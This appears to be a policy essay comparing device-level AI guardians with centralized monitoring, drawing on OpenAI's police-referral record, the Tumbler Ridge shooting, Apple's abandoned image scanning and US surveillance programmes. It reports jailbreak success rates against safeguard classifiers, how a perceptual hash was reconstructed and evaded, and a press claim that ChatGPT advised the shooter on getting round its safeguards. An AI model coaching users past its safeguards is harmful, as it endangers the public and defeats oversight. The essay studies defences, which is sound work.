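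Others questioned the security claims, arguing that attackers might feed the guardian false information about its user's personality instead of giving it orders. One sceptic pointed out that ordinary computers cannot run the best models, so most people would depend on servers that someone could hack to turn their guardians against them. Supporters answered that encrypted computing could protect the servers and that providers might compete on security.

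A commenter who had worked on a similar idea proposed replacing the one complete copy with several limited assistants, such as a legal assistant that could not buy anything and a shopping assistant that could not sign a settlement. These limits would also reduce the damage if an attacker took over an assistant. As with redlines, the safety would come from limits on the assistant rather than from its resemblance to the user.

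### Five hard cases

The table applies the six questions to five systems that are hard to classify as central or individual.

| System | Senses | Judges | Who writes the rules | Who hears of an alarm | What it can do | Can the person remove it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom tag | On the wearer | Centrally | The state | Monitoring officers | Warn, report, send police | Only where other sensors are watching | Informant, as part of central monitoring |
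| Alcohol interlock | In the car | In the car | Usually the state | The driver, and often an authority | Block | Not if a court ordered it | Chaperone, often also an informant |
| Chatbot that refuses | On company servers | On company servers | The company | Nobody, unless separate monitoring flags the chat | Warn, withhold its own help | No, but the person can use another model | Chaperone |
| Chatbot that alerts a trusted contact | On company servers | On company servers, then by staff | The company | Company reviewers, then the contact | Warn, alert the contact | Yes | Commitment device, judged centrally |
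| Local model with remote updates | On the device | On the device | Whoever controls the updates | Whoever the current rules specify | Whatever the current rules allow | Depends on whether the owner can refuse updates | Any of the four |

Attaching a sensor to each person, as with the freedom tag, does not decentralize anything if the judging stays central.

The same ignition interlock can be three kinds of guardian. It is a commitment device if a driver who worries about his own drinking installs it voluntarily, and a chaperone if a court orders it. If it also sends the court a record of failed tests, it is an informant as well.

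Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a set of rules for the company's AI models, a chatbot should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but refuse if they add that they want to buy enough explosives to fill it. When a person's intent is unclear, the chatbot should usually assume the best, and it should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. A guardian that follows these rules therefore stops mainly people who reveal what they are planning. For the worst weapons, however, the chatbot should withhold detailed steps whatever reason the user gives.

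The chatbot is also not supposed to make reports on its own. In one example, a user is frightened by a stranger outside the house, and OpenAI labels it "overstepping" for the chatbot to contact the police itself. But OpenAI monitors the chats separately. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag possible threats, trained staff review them, and the company notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. A single product can therefore have both a chaperone and a central monitor.

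OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a gentler arrangement, an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a seriously worrying way, the chatbot tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the team shares the concern, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the chat. The judgment is centralized, since strangers at the company read the conversation, but the user chose the arrangement and can cancel it at any time. The feature does not cover threats to other people, and somebody planning an attack would have no reason to sign up for a version that did.

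A remote update can turn a local model from an individual guardian into part of a centralized monitoring system without any visible change to the device. For example, a model that warns only its owner might, after an update, also send reports to a ministry. Who can change the model's rules, and whether the owner can inspect or refuse the change, therefore matter more than where the model runs.

### The opt-out dilemma

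If dangerous people can decline an individual AI guardian, it will mostly fail to reach them, but making guardians compulsory requires a central power to impose them. This casts doubt on the apparent advantage of individual guardians, which is that they offer protection without a powerful central body.

Forethought notes a mild form of the first problem in a tool meant to help people reflect on their own thinking. The people who would gain most from it may be among the least likely to adopt it, because their beliefs are too fixed. An attacker has a stronger reason to refuse a guardian, since it could stop the attack. If only 10 per cent of would-be attackers accept an optional guardian, and it stops 95 per cent of those who do, it stops 9.5 per cent of all would-be attackers, however many ordinary people use it. With 8,000 would-be attackers, and on Bostrom's assumption about how many it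 would take to devastate civilization, this removes only about 1 per cent of the danger.

Optional guardians would work better against impulsive people, who may not have thought to remove them, than against people who plan ahead. This matters if a weapon takes an afternoon to make, but a year would give even an impulsive attacker plenty of time to turn the guardian off.

A compulsory guardian avoids this problem, but some central body has to make manufacturers install it, approve its rules, punish people who remove it and deal with machines that never had one. That body need not see anyone's data, just as a government can order carmakers to fit alcohol sensors without learning which drivers failed a test. On the machines that have it, a compulsory guardian requires central power to set rules but not central access to everybody's lives.

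The difference shrinks when the defence must be more reliable. If a few thousand drivers disable their alcohol sensors, the police can ignore most of them and the roads will still be safer. If one unguarded computer could lead to a pandemic, the authorities would have to find every such computer, including old, imported and home-built ones. A search that thorough would require much of the surveillance that the guardians were meant to replace.

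### Universal defaults

One reply to the dilemma is to switch guardians on by default everywhere and let people remove them with some effort. Most people leave default settings alone. A few companies make the software on most phones, and a few others make the leading AI models, so defaults could reach billions of people without a law. Default guardians would stop many impulsive and unskilled attackers. Others would lose time learning how to remove the guardian and might make mistakes.

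AI companies already do something similar. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's rules for its Claude models include hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with bioweapons attacks. A personal assistant could follow its user's values in almost everything and still have a few limits of this kind. Most users would rarely notice them, though some biologists would. Companies have a reason to keep the list short. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

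Defaults are much weaker against skilled attackers. One person who works out how to remove a guardian can publish the method. Gwern suggests that a company building the guardians he proposes could release most or all of its software, which would give attackers an assistant that has no limits for them to remove.

Removing the guardian would not be much of a warning sign either. If 1 per cent of people in a city of ten million removed theirs, out of curiosity or concern for their privacy, that would be 100,000 people. Bostrom guesses that such a city has about ten would-be attackers, so even if all ten removed their guardians, the other 99,990 people who did so would be harmless.

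### Guardians for hazardous tools

The other reply is to make guardians compulsory only for dangerous tools. A guardian built into a DNA synthesizer affects only the people who use synthesizers. An attacker who refuses the guardian cannot use the machine, so refusing no longer defeats the defence. A central power still has to impose the rule, but it regulates a few thousand laboratories and suppliers instead of everybody's phone. Bostrom also recommends targeted measures against biological threats, including background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories, and licences for amateur biologists.

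This is the better reply where it applies, because it guards a step the attacker cannot skip. It fails if the weapon needs no special tool, as with Bostrom's bomb made of glass and metal. If an open-weight AI model on an ordinary laptop could guide a novice through most of the work of making a weapon, every laptop would be a hazardous tool, and the rule would apply to almost everyone. Regulators could then keep the rule narrow only by guarding a later step that still needs scarce equipment or materials, such as making the DNA.

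## What centralized monitoring has caught and missed

AI companies already search the conversations of hundreds of millions of people for signs of violence. Their record is short and mostly concerns shootings and threats, not weapons that could kill millions. It is still some of the most direct evidence on how well a central monitor judges what people intend.

### From a flagged chat to a police report

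By OpenAI's account, a case on ChatGPT can pass through five stages:

1. Software scans what users write and how their accounts behave. It includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as threatening and harmless), reasoning models, and tools that recognize copies of known files.
2. Trained staff read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass it on.
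3. After a serious breach, the company closes the account and may close the user's other accounts. It also tries to stop the user from opening a new one. The user can appeal.
4. A small number of cases suggest serious harm in the real world. Investigators examine these in more depth and assess the risk against structured criteria.
5. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police.

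Most cases stay between the company and the user, even when the company bans someone for violence. A ban takes away one tool and shows the user that somebody noticed, but the user can still carry out a plan by other means, and nobody outside the company learns that there may be one. The company's threshold for calling the police is therefore very important.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced measures that would act earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when the information could be misused. These measures work immediately and without police involvement, but they only withhold OpenAI's own help.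 The company has not defined the warning signs and says it is still working on recognizing them reliably.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

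O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company's software detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" in what she had written.

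She also had a second account. OpenAI runs a system that looks for banned users who come back, but it did not catch her. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

*Mother Jones* later published what it said were extracts from the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, without disclosing its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI closed her first account because she had asked about mass killings at a real shopping mall. The magazine also said that the chatbot advised her, on her second account, on getting around its safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to the news agency's requests for comment. If the report is accurate, the chatbot's refusals failed in addition to the monitoring behind them.

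Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI and Altman. In late September, the Canadian police were still investigating the shooting.

### Detection, judgement and re-identification

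OpenAI's system failed in more than one way in the Tumbler Ridge case, and the failures need different remedies, though people often describe the case as a single failure to call the police.

The software picked out the first account from among those of hundreds of millions of users, eight months before its owner killed anyone. It seems to have missed the second account, since O'Leary gives no sign that a reviewer saw anything written there before the attack. OpenAI has promised to reassess its thresholds regularly. It could make the software more sensitive, but that would also send reviewers more harmless chats.

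The reviewers misjudged the account in June 2025, though this is much easier to see in hindsight. They knew only what she had typed, and they were looking for signs of an imminent plan, but somebody can plan an attack without telling a chatbot. Under OpenAI's revised criteria, a case can justify a referral even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the account if it found it today.

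She also writes that OpenAI brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the revision began before the shooting. She doesn't mention any search of the accounts that reviewers had closed under the older criteria. Such a search would have been much less work than scanning every new chat, and it might have found this account.

The third failure was in re-identification, which means recognizing a banned person who returns. Someone whose account is closed may be able to open another with a different email address. OpenAI could make this harder by checking every user's identity documents, but it would then have a record, by legal name, of what each user had said. Better re-identification therefore requires more centralization, and it still would not detect a banned user who moved to another company's chatbot.

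No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Eby said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it. But the police would have received a report of disturbing chats with no imminent plan, and they would have needed legal grounds to act and a reason to keep following the case for eight months.

### Canada's response

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). One AI safety advocate told the news agency that the bill's effect would depend on how the government works out the details.

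Many of those details are still undecided. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticizes the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. A new Digital Safety Commission would supervise the companies. An opposition member told Parliament that, by the government's estimate, the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance.

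The bill is now before the House of Commons heritage committee. On 5 December 2026, the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to start on amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister responsible cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill there. Most of the argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of online hate, rather than when a chatbot company should call the police.

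### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. The company says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. OpenAI published the figure without a baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It gave no total for any earlier quarter, no number of users or chats, and no count of arrests or charges. If we assume that 500 million people used ChatGPT in those three months, the company reported about one user in 2.5 million.

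OpenAI discloses more about the requests it receives from governments than about its own referrals. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for user content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. In the first half of 2026, content requests rose to 146 and emergency requests to 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. A similar table of the company's own referrals and their outcomes would answer many of the open questions.

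The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new one every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but has not said which.

### Two arrests

OpenAI supported its claim about violent plots with links to two news stories, one about cyberstalking in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. OpenAI passed the farmer's chats to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the police arrested him in June 2026.

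Accounts of what he planned differ. Correio Braziliense (2026), a Brazilian newspaper, reported that he had written about killing his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. The story that OpenAI linked to, a Kyrgyz news site's summary of a BBC report, mentioned plans to kill the boy and attack police officers. In a third version, he meant to harm his son and himself.

Rijo reports that the authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter, because a violent sentence reads differently if the chatbot had just suggested a crime story, or if it had encouraged him.

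The third version comes from the OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents. It classifies the case as harm that the referral prevented, though it cites no verdict. A tally of successes drawn from such a database will therefore include accusations as if they were foiled crimes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar report in Florida. On 26 September 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’: Anthropic flags Claude chat to police* that the company's software flagged the messages and that a human team reviewed them and told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. By 30 September, she faced a felony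 charge under a law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism.

According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a diary. The same words can be a diary entry or a threat, depending on whether the writer means to act or to frighten someone, and the court may have to decide whether words typed to a chatbot threaten anybody at all. The case still went well for a central monitor, because the software, the reviewers and the police all acted within days and nobody was hurt.

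### Why the record cannot settle the matter

These cases show that a central monitor can find alarming chats and get police to visit the people who wrote them, but not how often those people were dangerous. The 200 referrals might include 150 people who were about to kill someone, or only five. An arrest does not settle this, because the police can arrest someone who would never have acted, and a conviction for making threats does not prove that the person would have carried them out.

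Nobody can calculate the system's sensitivity or false alarm rate without knowing how many chats the software flagged, how many the reviewers referred to the police, what the police found in each case, and what became of the people the reviewers decided not to refer. The shooter in Tumbler Ridge was in that last group, whose size is unknown.

Missed cases are the hardest to count. OpenAI found the second account because the attacker's name was in the news and the company went looking. A killer who used another company's chatbot, or a model running on a laptop, would not appear in OpenAI's records.

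A rise in referrals would not prove much. OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referral, so the number should go up even if its users are no more dangerous than before. It might also go up because reviewers now fear missing another case like Tumbler Ridge more than they fear sending the police to an innocent person's home.

### Withholding help with biology and hacking

None of the cases above involved a weapon of mass destruction. AI companies rely more on withholding help than on the police to prevent catastrophic misuse. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and add classifiers in case the training fails.

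Such a classifier reads what the user types and what the model writes, and can stop an answer partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these classifiers. Researchers first list what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it may explain how a common medicine works but not how to make a nerve agent. A language model then generates thousands of example conversations, both permitted and forbidden, including some that imitate known tricks for getting around safeguards, and the classifiers learn from these.

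The researchers tested the system with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4 per cent against one protected by the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by less than half a percentage point and required about 24 per cent more computing power. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge within a week.

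Other safeguards have also improved, but they can still be broken. AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, in every system they tested. But these jailbreaks are taking longer to find. For biological misuse, the experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

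A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would stop most impulsive users and many novices, but it is a small obstacle to a group willing to spend a year on a weapon. Monitoring makes the attack harder, because someone who tries hundreds of jailbreaks on a company's servers leaves hundreds of suspicious messages there, and the company can close the account long before a jailbreak works. Attackers can respond by spreading their attempts over many accounts, and the company then has to re-identify the same attacker across them.

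Attackers can also spread their work across several companies' services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the malicious users OpenAI investigates rarely use only one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. Each company then sees only part of the plan. To see all of it, a monitor would have to combine the records of competing firms in several countries.

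### Vetted access

Classifiers have particular trouble with computer security. Defenders look for the same flaws in a network as attackers do, so a request alone often does not show which of them sent it. A company therefore risks weakening defenders if it blocks these requests and helping attackers if it answers them.

Vetted access deals with this by judging the person instead of the request. In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber, in which users verify their identity to do security work that the company's safeguards might otherwise block. Businesses can apply for whole teams, and security researchers who need more capable or more permissive models can ask to join an invitation-only group. In 2025, OpenAI had already planned a similar scheme for life scientists.

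Giving vetted experts separate access resembles the rules for explosives, which quarries can buy but the general public cannot. It lets a company keep strict safeguards on its public models without stopping legitimate experts, and the company can make the difficult judgements on a much smaller number of applications instead of on millions of chats.

Vetting works badly against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, whose job gave him official access to the bacterium. He would have passed a company's identity check. Thieves can also steal vetted users' passwords, so companies still have to monitor vetted users.

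### Models that nobody monitors

Every measure described so far depends on the company's servers, so none covers someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Vetting also loses its purpose once people can download an equally capable model without applying. If the woman in Florida had used such a model as her diary, only she would have known what she wrote.

The largest open models need more powerful hardware than most people own, so many users rent servers. The server owners could monitor those users, but an attacker can look for an owner who doesn't.

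AISI found that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the average lag in general ability was about three months. Neither figure measures the lag in biology, where hands-on laboratory skill also matters.

The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use it. It can help a lot in computer security, where vetted defenders who get a powerful model half a year before everyone else can find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers have anything as good. Biological defences can't reach a billion people overnight the way a software update can reach a billion devices. Half a year is enough to start stockpiling masks or begin work on a vaccine, but not to protect most of the world. In biology, a delay helps mainly if governments use it to guard a later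 step, for example by extending DNA screening to every supplier.

### What mass surveillance by the state has found

States have monitored far more people than any chatbot company has, and for longer. The United States is the best-documented case, because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to secret files, has examined two of the country's largest monitoring programmes.

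The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of a very large share of the telephone calls in the United States under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The records contained the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not what people said. Analysts could start from a suspicious number and look up its contacts, then those people's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts. If each number has 75 contacts, the third step reaches more than 420,000 people.

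In January 2014 the Board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It found one case in seven years in which the records had arguably helped identify an unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. The programme mostly duplicated what investigators had already learned by other means. A majority of the Board recommended ending it, and in 2015 Congress banned this kind of bulk collection.

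Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, by contrast, lets agencies obtain the calls and messages of selected foreigners abroad from American communications companies. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American exchanges messages with a target, the agencies collect the American's side too, and the FBI can search for it later without a warrant.

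The Board has been much more positive about this programme. In 2014 it counted about 30 cases in which the information had first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots. In a second report in 2023, it again found the programme valuable for national security, but also found serious risks to privacy. Its members split three to two over the searches for Americans' messages, and the majority wanted a court to approve the search terms.

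Section 702, which started from particular suspects, found plots, while Section 215, which collected nearly everyone's call records, found almost nothing. This counts against monitoring everybody, but the comparison is not entirely fair, since Section 702 provides the content of messages and Section 215 provided only lists of calls. Bostrom's freedom tag would record far more than either. A programme like Section 702 also needs a suspect to start from, so it would miss a loner who has never contacted one. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may consist largely of such people.

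The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote stricter internal approval rules into law, and then rose to 7,413 in 2025. A fall this large suggests that the FBI could do without many of the earlier searches, although no public evidence shows what it might have missed.

Section 702 lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026, after a vote in the House of Representatives failed, as DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. Collection continued because a court had approved a year of it in March, and the law lets that approval run its course, until 17 March 2027 by one advocacy group's calculation. In November, intelligence leaders and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives, while more than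 25 civil society groups demanded a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

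## How a safety check on the user's own device works

OpenAI's reviewers and the NSA's analysts can judge only what reaches their computers. Client-side scanning moves the check to the user's phone or laptop, which examines content before encrypting or sending it. An individual guardian would work similarly but might also watch the user's actions. The best-documented design for client-side scanning is Apple's system for finding images of child sexual abuse, which the company announced in 2021 and later dropped.

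### From observation to alarm

The check has four steps:

1. The device observes something, such as a photo the user is uploading, a message or a command.
2. Software on the device compares it with a list of known items, or a small AI model scores how dangerous it looks.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the device warns the user, blocks the action or sends a report.
4. Updates from outside change the list, the model or the threshold.

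Nothing has to leave the device unless the check raises an alarm, and the check can work without an internet connection.

Moving the check to the user's device also has drawbacks, which fourteen computer security researchers describe in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a critique of client-side scanning (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). A company's servers can compare millions of accounts, as spam filters do when they learn from everyone who clicks "report spam", but a check on a phone has only its own user's data. The user can also take the software apart, and can try one disguise after another until something passes, without anyone else seeing the failed attempts.

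### Known items and new ones

Perceptual hashing finds copies of known items. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. Changing one pixel of a photo changes the whole string of an ordinary hash, but a perceptual hash stays the same or nearly the same when someone resizes the photo or turns it black and white. The device computes the hash of each photo and checks it against a list of hashes of known items. The list need not contain the photos themselves, which is important for abuse images because possessing them is a crime in many countries.

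A classifier can also detect items that nobody has listed, much as a phone's camera can detect a stranger's face. But it has to generalize from its training examples, and it sometimes does so wrongly.

Matching works well when the dangerous thing has a fixed form. DNA suppliers can compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens, and some photocopiers contain software that recognizes banknotes and blocks copying. Attack planning is harder to match because it varies and can look like ordinary work. One plotter may search for ventilation systems and another for crop-dusting aircraft, but engineers and farmers make similar searches for their jobs.

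Lists of suspicious words do not solve this problem. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses to search messages for talk of drugs and guns. They expect that if the list were used on everybody's phones, it would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. A good classifier would make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have to infer intent from words that harmless people also use.

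A classifier for weapons plans might also leak dangerous knowledge. A model that can recognize instructions for making a pathogen may have learned some of them, and researchers have repeatedly extracted training examples from AI models. The only real defence Abelson and colleagues know of is to keep the model on a server and cut off anyone whose queries look like an attempt at extraction. A universal guardian would instead put a copy on billions of devices.

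### Apple's plan to find abuse images

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse while uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Child protection organizations would supply the hashes of these images. According to a security review by Apple (2021), a hash would go on the list only if organizations under at least two different governments had submitted it. This was meant to stop a single government from adding, say, a photo of a protest. The list would be part of the operating system and would be the same for every user in the world.

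Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains how the company planned to avoid learning about innocent photos. For each photo, the phone would compute a hash, compare it with an encrypted copy of the list and produce a "safety voucher", an encrypted package containing the result and a low-resolution copy of the photo. The phone would not be able to determine whether there was a match.

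Apple could not tell either until an account had about 30 matches. It planned to use threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that, for example, any 30 pieces reconstruct the key but 29 reveal nothing about it. Each matching photo would give Apple one more piece. With enough pieces, Apple could open the vouchers of the matching photos but no others. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers to prevent Apple from counting the matches of anyone below the threshold.

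Apple would then check the opened images with a second, independent hash, and human reviewers would look at the low-resolution copies. If the reviewers confirmed the match, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organization that works with the police.

The threshold greatly reduced the number of false alarms. When Apple tested its hash on 100 million ordinary photos, 3 falsely matched the list. To be safe, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a person with 20,000 photos has a 2 per cent chance of at least one false match, so about 20 million out of a billion such people would have one. If Apple required 30 matches and the errors were independent, even somebody with five million photos would have less than a one in a trillion chance of reaching the threshold. In practice the errors would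 not be fully independent, since someone might take a burst of nearly identical photos that all match the same item, but human reviewers should catch such cases.

A guardian against catastrophic misuse could not easily copy this method. The method works because people who collect abuse images often have many of them, and each match is separate evidence. Thirty suspicious searches about a virus could all have the same innocent explanation, such as research for a novel about a pandemic, so they don't count as thirty separate pieces of evidence.

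### The withdrawal

Researchers soon found weaknesses in the hash. An early version was already on iPhones, and outsiders took barely two weeks to reconstruct it, according to Abelson and colleagues. Within 48 hours of the reconstruction's publication, people had made harmless images with the same hashes as other pictures. Such images could be used to flood Apple's reviewers with false alarms. Apple's second hash was a defence against this. In a separate study of perceptual hashing, researchers made almost invisible changes that let 99.9 per cent of the images they tried evade the scanner.

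The more important objection was that a system for finding one kind of image could also find other kinds. Apple promised to refuse any government that asked for this. Critics replied that it had already moved its Chinese users' data to centres run by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. They also worried that two allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same hashes.

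Apple postponed the plan and dropped it in December 2022. In August 2023, the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group, urged the company to revive it, arguing that it would have removed millions of abuse images while respecting privacy. In its reply, Apple (2023) agreed with its former critics that it could not build the system without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users". It argued that users could not be sure a tool built for one kind of surveillance would not later be used to look for political or religious activity, and that scanning would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit. Apple also mentioned parents whom other companies' systems had wrongly flagged for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

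The system never ran, so nobody knows how many offenders it would have caught. Offenders could have avoided it by turning off iCloud Photos, though many criminals fail to take simple precautions.

### Warnings that stay on the phone

At the same time, Apple announced a second feature, now called Communication Safety, which it kept. A classifier on a child's device looks for nudity in photos and videos that the child receives or is about to send. If it finds any, the device blurs the image, warns the child and offers help, such as messaging a trusted adult. Apple does not learn that this has happened. The feature is on by default for under-18s. In the software released in 2026, it also detects gore and violence.

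The original design would have told parents when a child under 13 went ahead and viewed or sent such a picture. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that these alerts could reveal children's sexuality to hostile families. Apple removed the alerts and later promised that the feature does not notify parents or anyone else. A child under 13 may now need a parent to enter a passcode before viewing the image. Children can also report someone who sends them nudity, and Apple may pass these reports to the police.

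Mistaken warnings from Communication Safety do little harm, because a teenager who gets one about a harmless beach photo can tap through it. A false report to the police could send officers to someone's home. A guardian that only warns can therefore use a much less accurate classifier than one that reports, but a person who means to do harm can also tap through its warnings.

The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) announces a planned law that would make companies block nude images on phones by default, rather than only warn about them. The block would cover the camera and every app until an adult passes an age check. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn that it means scanning. The European Union is still negotiating a permanent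 law on scanning private messages, and Tsai (2025) follows the dispute in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

### Bugs in Our Pockets

Abelson and colleagues argue that client-side scanning is mass surveillance even when it happens on the user's own device. Antivirus software also examines everything on a computer, but it does so to protect the owner, whereas a scanner that reports to the police works against the owner and searches everyone without a warrant or any reason for suspicion. It can also search things people never meant to share, such as private notes.

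They add that the high cost of surveillance has protected people from too much of it. An American wiretap cost an average of $119,000 in 2020, so the police had to choose their targets carefully. Once every phone has a scanner, adding something new to its search list costs little.

They also fear that scanners would make devices less secure. In 2009, China ordered computer sellers to include a program called Green Dam, which it presented as a pornography filter. The program also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Errors in its code allowed any website a user visited to take over the computer. A scanner inside the operating system can see everything the user does, and so can anyone who hijacks it. A scanner inside a single messaging app is less dangerous, but people can escape it by switching apps.

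The best-known reply came from two senior technical experts in British intelligence, writing in a personal capacity. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. They answered three of the main objections:

- **False alarms:** Somebody could send a victim harmless images that trigger the scanner, but several independent checks take place before a case reaches the police.
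- **Function creep:** Child protection groups could maintain one consistent list, with cryptographic guarantees that it contains only abuse images. Auditors could inspect it privately and vouch for it publicly.
- **Tampering:** Offenders who exchange images will use modified apps that don't report them. But a child whom an adult is grooming has no reason to disable a detector on the child's own phone.

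The last reply is the most useful for designing guardians. Levy and Robinson propose a language model on the child's device that looks for signs of grooming. If a conversation seems to be becoming dangerous, the app warns the child and suggests reporting it to a human moderator. The child wants protection, and the company sees the conversation only if the child agrees.

Catastrophic misuse resembles the exchange of abuse images between offenders, because the guardian would be on the attacker's own device and the victims would be strangers outside the conversation. Levy and Robinson accept that tampering is a real problem on an offender's device. Their answer to function creep also relies on auditors checking that every item on a list is an abuse image, and no one can list everything that a classifier for "attack planning" would flag.

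Levy and Robinson also doubt that the police could do much with an unexplained score, such as a tip that an AI thinks someone is "probably involved in something dodgy". A surveillance order or an arrest requires more evidence than that. A guardian that reports would therefore have to send some of the material it examined, which weakens the privacy that judging it on the device was supposed to provide. A guardian that only blocks would not have this problem.

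### Proving that a guardian is running

Remote attestation is a partial answer to tampering. It lets a device prove to an outsider which software it has started, using a security chip with a secret key that the owner cannot extract by ordinary means. The proof works as follows:

1. As the device starts up, each piece of software computes an ordinary hash of the next piece before running it. The chip records these hashes.
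2. The user asks for something from outside, such as access to a powerful AI model. The provider's server replies with a random number.
3. The chip signs the random number and the recorded hashes with its secret key.
4. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes belong to approved software, including the guardian. If not, it denies access.

The random number stops the user from reusing an old proof after removing the guardian. Some banking apps already use similar checks to keep out phones with modified operating systems. The provider does not have to learn what the user has been doing, and some versions of the technique hide which device sent the proof.

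Apple's abandoned plan would also have helped users verify the provider's rules. Apple would have published a hash of the whole image list for each version of its operating system, so that users could compare it with the list on their own phones. A compulsory guardian would need both this kind of check and attestation, which lets the provider verify the user's software, if people were to have any reason to trust it.

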